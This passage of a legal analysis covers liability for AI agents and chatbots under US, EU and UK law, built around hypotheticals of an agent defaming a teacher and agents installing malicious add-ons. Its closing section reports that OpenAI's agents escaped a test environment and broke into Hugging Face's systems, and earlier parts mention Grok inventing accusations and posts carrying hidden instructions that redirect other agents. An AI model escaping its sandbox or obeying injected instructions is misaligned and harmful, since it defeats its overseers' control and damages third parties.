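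Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works. But the Berlin court had to decide whether the search engine had used the trade marks in its own commercial communication, and it didn't rule on the DSA. SKW Schwarz suggests that the decisions can be reconciled because the Berlin answers largely stayed within the search results, while the Munich summary went beyond them. The teacher's claim would depend on whether the AI repeated an accusation or invented it, much as it would under Section 230.

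### Whether generative services are intermediaries at all

The German cases are part of a wider dispute about whether a service that generates text can be an intermediary. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) explains the main objection, which is that a chatbot's users provide only the prompt and the system produces the answer. If producing the answer counts as creating content, the company running the chatbot is a content provider, and the exemption was never meant for content providers.

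Other scholars discussed in the article argue that some chatbots are search engines under the DSA, because its definition doesn't depend on the format of the results. This mostly affects whether the DSA's risk duties apply to a service like ChatGPT. A company could have those duties without being exempt for every sentence its model writes, since Article 6 still requires the information to come from a recipient of the service. The article concedes that generative AI fits the existing categories badly, but proposes applying the DSA anyway and giving these companies the exemption in return for managing risks. Article 6 doesn't currently provide for that exchange, though it may be good policy.

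Whether the exemption applies can also differ within one service. If a user uploads a document to a chatbot and shares it through a public link, the company's storage of that document is ordinary hosting. The company has a much weaker claim to the exemption if its model writes a false summary of the document.

### Russmedia and the duty to check before publication

The teacher may be able to avoid the hosting exemption by suing under data protection law. On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice decided *X v. Russmedia*, a case about a 2018 advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site run by Russmedia. An unknown person had used a woman's photographs and phone number to present her as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

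Removing illegal content that quickly would normally satisfy the hosting exemption. The Court held that Russmedia couldn't rely on the exemption because the woman's claim was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a controller is anyone who decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. The Court found that Russmedia was a joint controller with the advertiser because Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, decided how to present them, and reserved broad rights in its terms to reuse them.

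The Court expects such a controller to identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person described (Woods, 2025, *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*). If not, the controller must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures to make copying harder. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls this a departure from the Court's long-standing case law on hosts.

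*Russmedia* may matter more than Article 6 for agents' posts about named people. The GDPR applies to information about any identifiable living person, so the teacher can use it, although the publisher in Munich couldn't because it was a company. The duty to check doesn't depend on a complaint, on whether the deployer is a recipient, or on what a moderation agent knows. Moltbook looks at least as much like a controller as Russmedia did, because it ranks the posts and has given agents a schedule for visiting the site.

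The teacher would have difficulty relying on the checks the Court described because they concern sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life. The GDPR's categories of sensitive data don't include accusations of theft. It has a separate rule for data about criminal convictions and offences, but it isn't clear whether that rule covers a stranger's unproven accusation or, if it does, whether *Russmedia* would require the same checks. Her case would be much clearer if the agent had written that she had a psychiatric illness. But even for ordinary personal data, a controller needs a legal basis for publishing and must take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate.

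Some lawyers read the judgment more narrowly. Vischer's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) argues that reading it as the end of the hosting exemption misunderstands the Court's reasoning. The exemption still applies to claims outside data protection law, including ordinary defamation. The site's terms and its anonymous advertisements also mattered, so a host with less control over what it publishes might not be a controller. Taylor Wessing (2025) focuses on whether the operator has enough control over the data, but expects the reasoning to apply to the DSA as well as the older directive.

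Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court on the case, had recommended the opposite result. Article 2(4) of the GDPR gives his view some support, because it leaves the liability rules for intermediaries unaffected. The Court held that those rules can't weaken the GDPR's protection. That is hard to reconcile with the wording, but the Court's Grand Chamber decided the case and national courts have to follow it.

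MediaLaws' *Online platforms liability and the processing of sensitive data* stresses that the Court required only targeted measures, not general monitoring. In practice the two differ little, because a site can't find the advertisements that contain sensitive data without examining the others. On a network of agents, at least, a short delay for an automated check would inconvenience nobody. Consent is a much harder problem, because an agent that writes about a stranger's health will almost never have the stranger's permission. Moltbook would have to block most such posts, including some that are lawful, or find another exception in the GDPR, such as the one for information that people have clearly made public themselves.

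### The EU answer to Case A

If an outside agent accuses the teacher on Moltbook, the exemption probably protects Moltbook from an ordinary damages claim until it learns that the post is illegal. Her notice should contain the exact link and some evidence that the accusation is false. If Moltbook then leaves the post up, she can seek damages under national law, and she can ask a court to order its removal even if Moltbook is still exempt. She can also bring a claim under the GDPR, which the hosting exemption doesn't cover. However, *Russmedia* doesn't clearly establish that Moltbook should have checked an accusation of theft before it was posted.

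If Grok invents the accusation on X, the exemption probably does not apply. The Hamburg and Munich decisions both favour the teacher, although they are provisional, come from lower courts, and concern orders to stop rather than damages. In Germany she could obtain such an order without proving that X or xAI was at fault. Her case would be harder if Grok had accurately reported that another account called her a thief, because X could then use the Berlin court's reasoning to argue that the accusation was somebody else's.

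## Duties to assess and reduce risks under the DSA and the UK Online Safety Act

The teacher in Case A can use the rules on liability only after an agent has accused her. The DSA also requires the largest services to assess and reduce risks in advance, and the UK's Online Safety Act requires something similar of services of every size. Operators owe these duties to the public rather than to a particular victim, and it is mostly regulators who enforce them. A platform can therefore breach its duties before anyone is hurt, or comply fully and still carry the accusation. The duties apply whether or not the platform qualifies for the hosting exemption.

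### What the DSA requires of very large services

Article 34 applies to very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). They must assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design, functioning or use of their service and its "related systems". The DSA doesn't define a systemic risk, but it lists four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and consumer protection
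- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical or mental well-being, and gender-based violence

A design that leads thousands of agents to repeat false accusations could be a systemic risk, though a single false accusation normally would not be. The DSA's preamble, in the adopted text from the Council of the European Union, suggests considering how many people a harm could affect, how likely it is, and how hard it would be to undo.

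The service also has to examine what makes each risk worse, including its recommendation algorithms, moderation, terms of service, advertising and handling of data. Article 34 mentions "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", and the preamble gives bots and fake accounts as examples. That wording covers a thousand agents promoting a scam. The service must also consider the risk that an honest owner's agent will falsely report a theft, because Article 34 covers ordinary use as well as exploitation.

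Article 35 then requires the operator to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It lists eleven types, such as redesigning features, changing the terms and conditions, testing algorithms, handling complaints faster and labelling deepfakes. The operator chooses among them and must consider their effect on free expression.

Under Article 37, the service pays for an independent audit of this work at least once a year. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and researchers who meet fewer conditions can use data that is already public. This access could help researchers identify autonomous agents, which Li had to guess from the timing of posts on Moltbook. A designated platform might have to provide its connection records, although it can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken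 its security. The teacher couldn't use Article 40 to find the deployer, because it gives access only for research and for supervision of the platform.

### Fines and compensation

Only the European Commission enforces these duties as a regulator. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and add daily penalties if the company ignores its decision. It must first send the company preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. If users face an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order temporary measures before it finishes the case.

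None of this money goes to victims. Article 54 lets "recipients of the service" seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but the teacher may never have used the platform. She could argue that she became a recipient when she opened the page to read the agent's post, since the definition covers people who use a service to find information. A court might accept this, but it would be odd for her claim to depend on whether she read the post herself or heard about it from a colleague.

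Causation would be harder to prove. She would have to show that the accusation would not have appeared, or would have done less damage, if the platform had assessed its risks properly. If the platform had ignored her notice, she could rely on that failure much more easily than on a poor annual report. The owners who lost files in Case B are more clearly recipients, because they have accounts and use the service through their agents. They could have a good claim if the platform had identified destructive add-ons in its own assessment and then done nothing about them.

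### Counting users when most accounts are agents

The Commission can designate a service that has at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about 10% of the population. The count relies largely on what companies report. Amazon announced in February 2023 that its European store had passed the threshold, according to a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025). Smaller services have no duties under Articles 34 and 35, as the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, confirms in its second report on systemic risks.

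Under Recital 77 of the DSA's preamble, companies count anyone who sees or hears something on the service at least once in the period, even if that person never registers or posts. They may leave out "automated users such as bots or scrapers" if they can do so without further tracking or processing of personal data. Leaving them out is easy on an agents-only network, because the operator already knows that the posting accounts are supposed to be agents.

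Even without Recital 77, agents may not count toward the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly recipients in the EU, because a recipient has to be a natural or legal person. Their deployers probably do count, but only once each, however many agents they run. Moltbook could hardly deny that deployers are recipients, since it can use the hosting exemption only if they are. In February it had about 88 agents for each owner. At that ratio, a network with 45 million agents would have only about 511,000 owners, and more than 44 million other people in the EU would have to read it each month for it to reach the threshold.

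Moltbook's 2.9 million registered agents would be only about 6% of the DSA's threshold for designation, even if all of them counted and were in the EU. Moltbook also isn't covered merely because Meta owns it. Facebook and Instagram are designated services, but the DSA counts each service separately.

A threshold based on human users makes sense for risks that grow with the audience, such as election propaganda. It fits Case B poorly, because a registry that few people visit could still supply a destructive add-on to agents on a million computers.

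### What an assessment of agents would contain

Article 34 of the DSA requires a risk assessment every year and before a service introduces a feature "likely to have a critical impact" on its risks. If Meta decided to let Moltbook's agents post on Facebook, the change would surely qualify, because it would admit millions of accounts that post without human review. Meta would have to finish the assessment before the launch and send it to the Commission and the Irish regulator. If agents instead arrived on their own, by logging in through their owners' browsers as Perplexity's Assistant does on Amazon, there would be no launch to trigger a special assessment, but Meta would still have to cover them in its next annual one.

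The assessment would start by describing the system, including how owners register agents, what the instruction file contains, how often agents fetch it, and whether Meta supplies their model. It would also cover the parts of Facebook that agents affect, such as the feed and the complaints system. The instruction file would be a related system, so it would be hard to justify leaving it out on the ground that it sits on Moltbook's server.

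Meta would then have to identify specific risks in each of the four groups. Defamation and malicious add-ons belong under illegal content. Exposing private information threatens fundamental rights, a thousand agents run by one owner could make a political view look popular, and an agent might encourage a teenager to self-harm. Agents also create a risk that human users mostly don't, because one post with hidden instructions could change what thousands of other agents do next.

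Meta could estimate how likely and how serious these risks are by running test agents on a closed copy of Facebook. It could plant an accusation against an invented teacher and count how many agents repeated it, or plant a link to a harmless add-on and count how many installed it. It could also measure how long owners took to respond to a warning. Existing figures would be a weak substitute, because the two studies of Moltbook's content give very different estimates of how much of it is malicious.

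Meta should base its measures on these results. If new agents caused most of the trouble, Meta could cap what they do on their first day, as Moltbook did. If agents spread bad add-ons, Meta could block links until a scanner had checked them. It could also limit the number of agents per owner, verify owners' identities, label agents' posts, and give moderators a way to stop an agent and alert its owner. Meta would have to check that each measure worked, since not all of Moltbook's changes had the intended effect.

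A good auditor would repeat some of the tests and check a sample of complaints instead of just reading Meta's report. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", Meta has a month after receiving the recommendations to set out how it will follow them or explain why it won't. Meta must publish the assessment, the measures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report. It can remove confidential details, which would matter because a full description of how it detects malicious agents would help people evade detection. It must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

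The European Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements suggests what it would look for on platforms used by AI agents. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), it criticised Meta for not properly assessing tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos of public figures. It said the risk had remained largely unchanged through four annual reports, and that Meta had failed to adapt its measures to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam advertisements, often automatically. The Commission suggested verifying advertisers and making it easier to report many advertisements at once. These findings are preliminary, but similar criticisms would apply to a platform that knew its agents were spreading malicious add-ons and repeated the same risk assessment every year.

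### Whether ChatGPT's designation covers its agents

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* notes that it is the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly EU users over six months, according to Search Engine Journal. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

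The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts, including by searching the web (Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026)). This leaves it unclear how far the duties extend when ChatGPT doesn't search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the user figure covers only search, while much ChatGPT use involves no search. The designation doesn't appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess.

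Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it answers from its training alone, because people use it for the same purpose. That stretches the DSA's definition, which refers to searches of "in principle, all websites". But they also give a practical reason to assess the whole service. ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, and by one estimate they cite, it does so for 46% of queries. A risk assessment that covered only those answers would leave out many conversations that look the same to the user.

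Whether OpenAI has to assess the risks of its agents should depend on how closely they are connected to search. If a customer asks ChatGPT to find a coffee machine and an agent then orders twelve, the search and the purchase are parts of one task, so OpenAI should assess the risk to consumers. An agent that only reorganises files on someone's computer has much less to do with a search engine. The Commission doesn't seem to have said how close the connection must be.

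Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises providers of any AI assistant with web search to prepare for designation under the DSA, because the Commission looked at what ChatGPT does rather than what OpenAI calls it.

### The Grok investigation and the fine on X

Grok is built into X, which was already a VLOP, so the Commission didn't need to designate Grok separately. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress or sexualise them. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened formal proceedings to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it sent the required report beforehand (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The same day, the Commission extended an older investigation of X to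 cover the planned switch to a feed based on Grok (CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026)).

The Grok investigation was still pending on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports. In one report, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. The argument is convincing for the @grok account, which replies in X's own threads. X would have a better case for leaving out the separate Grok app, which people can use without visiting X.

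X would have to assess the outside agents that its users connect. It could say that these agents are not part of its systems because it doesn't operate them, but Article 34 also covers how people use the service.

The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 did not concern Articles 34 or 35. It was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Hendrix 2025, *Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk’s X*), and it followed preliminary findings on deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data (Slaughter and May, *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*). The deceptive design was X's blue checkmark, which people could buy without X meaningfully checking who they were.

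The checkmark finding could still matter to agent networks, because the ban on deceptive design also applies to platforms below the 45-million-user threshold, unless they belong to small businesses. If Moltbook labelled an agent "human-verified" but had checked only that somebody controlled an X account, it could face a similar complaint.

X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). Meanwhile, the Commission has approved X's compliance plan (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

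### The AI Act's duties for model developers

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but it places the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties don't depend on how many people use a platform.

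Verfassungsblog explains why duties on model developers can't replace duties on the services people use. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but some safeguards, such as a warning or a way to interrupt a harmful conversation, have to be in the service. Similarly, Meta could train its Muse model not to accuse private people of crimes, but only a network's operator can limit how often agents post there.

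The DSA and the AI Act overlap when a designated platform builds an AI model into its service. Under the AI Act's preamble, a platform that manages its risks under the DSA is then presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover.

Neither set of duties clearly applies to the software between the model and the platform. OpenClaw, for example, is neither a model nor a very large platform. But its developers decide whether an agent asks its owner before installing an add-on, and this check may be the most useful safeguard in Case B.

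### Bots as users under the UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search services and to "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter content from other users, if the service has sufficient links to the UK. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. They have further duties if children are likely to use them. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act has no threshold like the DSA's 45 million users, so Moltbook could have duties in the UK long before it had any under Article 34 of the DSA.

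Under section 55 of the Online Safety Act, content counts as a user's if the user produced or shared it with an automated tool. A bot may also count as a user itself if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the provider nor someone acting for the provider controls it. Most agents on Moltbook fit both rules. The first rule applies because deployers use the agents as tools to post. It would still apply if Moltbook argued that the agents can't be users because its instruction file gives it control of them.

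Grok is harder to classify under the UK act. X controls the @grok account, so the account can't be a user. Grok's reply may still count as user-generated content if the person who tagged Grok was using it as a tool to post the reply. That reading seems right when someone asks for an altered photograph and Grok posts it, but strained when someone asks an innocent question and Grok invents a theft. The UK act may be weaker here than the DSA, which covers an operator's own agent as part of the service.

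In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom told companies that AI-generated content that users share on a user-to-user service has the same status as content made by people, and that AI tools that search several websites or databases can be search services. Ofcom began investigating X in January 2026 after the reports about Grok's images. The following month it said it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images, because the act does not cover every chatbot. In October it warned X about illegal hate and terrorist content (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)), but it doesn't seem to have announced a decision on Grok.

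The Online Safety Act would probably do little for the teacher. Its duties concern content that amounts to a criminal offence, and in England defamation is only a civil wrong. Sending a message is an offence if the sender knows it is false and intends it to cause serious enough distress. For a bot's post, section 192 requires the platform to consider the state of mind of the person who controls the bot, or who the platform can assume controls it. A deployer who dictated the lie might have committed the offence, but one who had never heard of the teacher would not have. The more autonomous the agent was, the less likely it is that Moltbook had a duty to remove the post. The act also does not expressly give victims a right to damages.

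### Whether "systemic risk" is too vague to enforce

Critics argue that Article 34's four groups of risks cover almost every harm a large website could cause, while Article 35 never specifies how much reduction is enough. A company that wants to admit agents can't, for example, look up how many posts a day to allow them. Article 35 requires yearly reports that include best practices, but in July 2026 the Board still declined to call any practice "best" or even "good", and said its report was not guidance on compliance. Some critics also fear for free speech, because the preamble tells services to consider lawful content that contributes to a risk, and the Commission could use this to push them to remove it.

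Defenders reply that a precise list written in 2022 would have left out networks of AI agents. It makes sense for the operator to describe the risks first because it has the data. The Commission must explain its objections before it fines anyone, and the EU courts can review the result. Individual cases then make the duty more specific, as with Meta's scam advertisements. Another example is the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, which gives preliminary findings on the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations.

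The defenders are right about the procedural duties. The Commission can establish whether X sent it an assessment before adding Grok's image features without having to define systemic risk. The critics have a stronger point about whether an assessment or a safeguard was good enough, and slow enforcement prolongs that uncertainty. The first investigation of X took two years to produce a fine, even though the fine was for breaches of more specific rules. The Commission would have a fairly simple case against a platform that admitted agents without assessing them at all, but it would have much more trouble proving that a limit of fifty posts a day should have been ten.

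## What a victim must prove when no exemption applies

A platform operator that loses Section 230 or the EU hosting exemption can still win in court, because the victim must prove that the operator was careless or helped someone else commit a wrong. Meta couldn't use Section 230 in *Bouck*, but the plaintiffs still lost. If the victim sues a developer, she may also be able to argue that the agent was a defective product.

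### Negligence by the operator

To win a negligence case, a US plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and caused her harm as a result. Duty is often the hardest of these to show against a platform, because American common law generally doesn't require a defendant to protect one person from another unless the defendant created the danger or has a special relationship with either of them.

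In *Dyroff*, the heroin case, the Ninth Circuit's second reason for dismissal was that the social network owed no duty, because its neutral recommendations had not created the danger. A registry that only stores add-ons could make the same argument against the owners in Case B. The argument would be harder for Moltbook to make if it used its instruction file to tell agents to install whatever other agents recommended.

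The victim must also show that a reasonable operator would have expected this kind of harm, though not necessarily the exact incident. Investigators have found so many malicious skills on ClawHub that any registry should now expect destructive add-ons. Anyone who runs a language model likewise knows that its output sometimes includes fabricated claims about real people.

But an operator can know about a danger and still have taken reasonable care. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false statement, in response to a journalist, that he had been accused of embezzlement. The Georgia judge found no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable AI company, since it had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. Walters argued that releasing a model that makes such mistakes was careless in itself, but the judge thought that accepting this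 argument would amount to imposing strict liability.

The schoolteacher in Case A would face the same difficulty if Grok accused her on X, because under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states can't hold a publisher liable for defaming a private person unless the publisher was in some way at fault. She would have a better case than Walters, because strangers would read Grok's post on a public page, while the journalist in his case did not believe ChatGPT. She could argue that a reasonable operator would stop its agent from accusing private people of crimes unless it can cite a source. Her best evidence would be a complaint that X had ignored.

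A pending case may show how much an ignored warning matters. In Edelson PC's complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman says a ChatGPT user stalked her. Her first claim is negligent entrustment, the rule that can make someone who lends a car to a known drunk driver liable for the crash. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says OpenAI called her report about the man "extremely serious and troubling" but never restricted his account. If a court accepts this theory, a person who had warned a platform about a particular agent could argue that the platform should have cut it off. That person would still have to overcome Section 230 if the agent had only posted something.

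### Secondary liability after *Taamneh* and *Cox*

A plaintiff can also argue that the operator aided someone else's wrong. In 2017 a gunman from the terrorist group ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at a nightclub in Istanbul. As Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) recounts, Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter, arguing that the companies knew ISIS was using their services to recruit and raise money and did not stop it.

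The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing. The companies' algorithms had treated ISIS's material like any other content, and failing to remove more of it wasn't participation. The case concerned a terrorism statute, and the law firm Akerman notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the decision "narrow in important respects". But the Court took its definition largely from the common law, so judges in ordinary tort cases are likely to use it too.

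The rule became even stricter in copyright cases after the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years, an agent for the record companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices that its subscribers' connections were being used for piracy. Cox warned and suspended subscribers but terminated only 32 for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

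On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. To prove that intent, the plaintiff must show either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. It isn't enough that the provider knew about the infringement and did too little to prevent it. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected an older test, under which a defendant was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

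Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the majority had left out liability for aiding and abetting. Under the new rule, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without being liable even if the customer admits that another company cut him off because of years of piracy. She would instead have ruled for Cox because it didn't know who had infringed. Each notice identified a connection, which a whole household or university might share.

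An operator that merely hosts agents would easily avoid liability under the majority's test, because a network or registry has many lawful uses. But *Cox* doesn't control state tort law, so a victim in Case A or B could still sue for aiding and abetting.

That claim can fail when the agent is autonomous, because an operator is liable for aiding a wrong only if someone committed one. If the deployer had never heard of the teacher and took reasonable care, the deployer hasn't wronged her, and neither has the agent, since software owes her no duty. Secondary liability therefore helps victims less the more independently an agent acts. Case B is different because the add-on's author did commit a wrong, even if nobody can find them.

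### What an operator knows about a million agents

The operator of a large registry can be practically certain that some agent will install a harmful add-on today. Just under 1% of ClawHub's skills were malicious in April, so an agent that picked ten at random would have had about a 9% chance of getting at least one malicious skill.

This general knowledge is probably not enough for aiding and abetting. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The Supreme Court accepted that the makers knew some dealers were selling illegally. But Howe (2025) reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* that Mexico had not identified those dealers. A plaintiff who can't identify particular wrongs has to show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", which is much harder.

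Sotomayor pointed out in *Cox* that courts can infer intent when a defendant acts knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person. This rule is awkward to apply to large-scale activities. A company that digs a long enough tunnel can be nearly certain that a worker will get hurt, but nobody would say it intended the accident. A sensible court would therefore require that the defendant knew about a particular add-on, agent or victim.

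A good complaint can give a registry that knowledge because, unlike the notices to Cox, it can identify the exact file and the account that published it. If the registry confirms that the file wipes disks but leaves it up, it knows that the next agent to install the file will probably destroy its owner's data, and a court could reasonably find that the registry aided the author. The registry could reply that it gave the file no special treatment. That argument helped the companies in *Taamneh*, but they had no comparable knowledge of the attack in Istanbul.

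It is less clear what an operator knows when its own moderation agent flags the file and no employee reads the warning. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An operator that missed one warning among millions would seldom meet that test, but one that switched off the warnings to avoid learning about bad add-ons might. A victim who can establish a duty would usually do better to sue for negligence, because she would then have to show only that the operator should have known.

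### Whether an agent is a product under US law

Product liability is often strict, so plaintiffs would like courts to treat AI systems as products. American courts have long distinguished products from the information in them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book weren't a product. But it noted that courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them like a compass. It also suggested that faulty software might be a product too.

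Judge Anne Conway drew a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had used Character.AI, an app in which people talk to AI-generated characters. In May 2025, Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also let Garcia proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component of the app.

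No appeals court reviewed that ruling. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case after the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and gave them 90 days to finalise the terms. The agreement also covered Character.AI's two founders, and the defendants settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

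No US court seems to have ruled since then on whether an AI's output is itself a product. Florida's suit against OpenAI may lead to a ruling, since two of its ten counts are for product liability (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). Plaintiffs can sometimes win without such a ruling. In the Los Angeles litigation over social media addiction, the judge dismissed the product claims in 2023 but allowed the negligence claims, and a jury later found Meta and Google liable.

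Conway's distinction hurts the teacher, who complains about what an agent said, but helps the owners in Case B, who can criticise the agent's design. They would usually have to show that a safer design was practical, and one is, because the agent could ask before installing a stranger's add-on or run the add-on where it can't reach the owner's files. Strict liability applies only to commercial sellers, so the volunteers behind a free program like OpenClaw would probably not be strictly liable, but the owners could still sue them for negligence.

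### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to pass implementing laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A 1985 directive continues to cover older products. An agent released in November 2026 could later come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

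A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm, so developers can't escape liability by saying that an agent learned to misbehave on its own. A firm that puts its name on someone else's product also counts as the manufacturer, so X could count as Grok's manufacturer if it presented Grok under its own brand.

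The directive doesn't apply to free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so OpenClaw's contributors might be exempt. But a company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells is liable for any defects in it.

Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
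- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

Reputation isn't on the list, so the teacher couldn't recover for the damage to hers. If the accusation caused a diagnosed depression, she could try to claim for that, but she would have to persuade a court that the agent was defective and that her complaint wasn't just about information, which isn't a product. The customer in Case C who paid for twelve coffee machines suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover either.

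The owners in Case B have a stronger claim because destroyed data is on the list. But they can't get compensation for files they used even partly for work, or for files they can restore from a backup at no cost. This excludes much of the most valuable data, such as a client's project lost by a freelance designer, though someone who loses a decade of family photographs may have a claim.

The agent's developer isn't automatically responsible for every add-on, because making it technically possible to install one doesn't count as consenting to the add-on. The owners would have to argue that the agent itself was unsafe because it installed strangers' code without asking. If they succeed, the developer can't reduce the damages by blaming the add-on's author, though a court can reduce them if an owner was also at fault. The developer's terms can't limit this liability.

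An online marketplace is liable only if it lets consumers buy from traders and makes an average consumer think that the platform itself, or a trader under its control, is supplying the product. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A registry of free add-ons by hobbyists would rarely meet these conditions. A victim could argue that a commercial registry is a distributor. Distributors have the same duty to name someone, but the victim wouldn't have to show that consumers would be misled about who supplies the product. The registry could reply that an add-on written mostly in plain language is information rather than software, but this argument is weak because the agent carries out the instructions much as a computer runs a program.

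The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

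None of this helps with ordinary negligence claims. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. To prove that a deployer or platform was careless, the teacher has to rely on whatever help with evidence her country's law provides.

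### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI built and ran the agents itself, so it can't say that a customer deployed them. A negligence claim by Hugging Face would avoid many of the difficulties in Case B. Since OpenAI's own testing created the danger, a court would probably find a duty of care, and AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy.

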